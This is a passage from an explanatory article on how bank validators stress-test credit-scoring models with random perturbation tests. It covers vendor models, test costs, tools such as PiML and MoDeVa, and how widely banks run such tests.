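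If the model had failed again, the validators would have needed another new sample, because a sample becomes less independent as a test each time the developers see the failures in it and adjust the model.

### Testing a supplier's model

A bank that buys its model may only be able to send it records and read the scores. That access is enough to run the random test, but the bank has to adapt the test.

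Cost limits the size of the test. At a hypothetical five cents per score, 505,000 scores would cost $25,250. Scoring 1,000 applicants and 20 variants of each would cost $1,050. To keep enough people with short histories in the smaller test, the validators could include 500 of them and weight the results to match their true share of applicants. The contract must also allow the use of customers' data for the test.

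The supplier may also return less detailed output, such as a grade from A to E instead of a probability. The bank then cannot see small changes in the probability unless they change the grade, so a directed search has little to guide it. If the supplier looks up the applicant's credit file itself, the bank cannot alter the file, but it can still change the score it receives and measure the effect on its own decisions.

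The supplier may also change the model without notice. Informa Connect lists such updates among the events that should prompt immediate reassessment. The bank can score the same 200 records every week for $10. If the scores change, the supplier may have changed the model, though some suppliers' scores also depend on the date.

When a test fails, the validators can't see inside the model to find the cause. They can report the saved cases to the supplier, but in the meantime the bank can only change how it uses the model, by adding input checks, referring cases to a person, adjusting the scores or limiting the model's use.

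### What tools do bank validators use?

The best-documented tool is PiML, which is free to use. *PiML Toolbox for Interpretable Machine Learning Model Development and Validation* (Sudjianto, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced it when all five authors worked in corporate model risk at Wells Fargo. In a few lines of code, PiML's own example trains a neural network on the Taiwanese credit-card data, excluding the credit limit and personal fields, and runs the robustness test.

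The test measures how far the model's performance falls, not how many decisions change, so the hypothetical bank would have to calculate its 1.2% and 9% separately. The perturbation size also needs care, because for a categorical variable such as education it is the chance that the program redraws the value, and the new value can be the same as the old one. In the example in PiML's guide, three categories have shares of 30%, 30% and 40%. At a perturbation size of 0.3, only about 20% of records change.

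PiML can also test only the "worst" records, which in the guide's example are the 30% with the largest prediction errors. In a model that predicts loan default, many of these are borrowers who seemed safe and then defaulted. The bank can't identify them when they apply, so this option doesn't replace testing segments defined by fields the bank knows at that point.

MoDeVa is a newer commercial toolkit with a free tier for developers. Version 2.1.0, released in July 2026, includes robustness and fairness tests, model comparisons, and results by segment. Solytics Partners' *Unlock Speed, Scale, and Depth in AI/ML Analytics*, a sales page for the product, lists Agus Sudjianto, co-creator of PiML, as a senior adviser. TanML offers stress tests and editable validation reports without requiring the user to write code.

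These tools save programming time, but the bank still has to set its own test budget and pass marks. A validator who accepts the default noise level is testing for errors of a size that no one at the bank has measured.

### How many banks run these tests?

Nobody appears to have published a count of the banks that run fuzz or perturbation tests on their models. Wells Fargo's model risk staff have developed such tests and released papers and software on them, but these don't show how often Wells Fargo or any other bank uses the tests.

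In a 2024 survey by RMA, a risk management association for bankers, more than 90% of respondents said they formally reviewed their highest-risk models once a year, though a formal review need not include any perturbed inputs. Risk.net's 2026 study found that banks are automating tests of generative AI, though the scope varies widely. Risk.net also reports in its *Model risk* coverage that model managers expect the first line, the business units that build and use models, to take charge of testing AI.

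Staffing may limit how many banks go further. ProSight's *Professionals Assess Practice Under SR 11-7, Durable Themes for SR 26-2* reports that banks of all sizes lack the model risk staff they want. McKinsey's *Evolving model risk management in the age of AI* reports that validations rose by more than 10% in a year, and that about 80% of banks expect more models to need validation the following year. Once set up, random tests take little staff time to run, but people still have to trace the failures and check the repairs.
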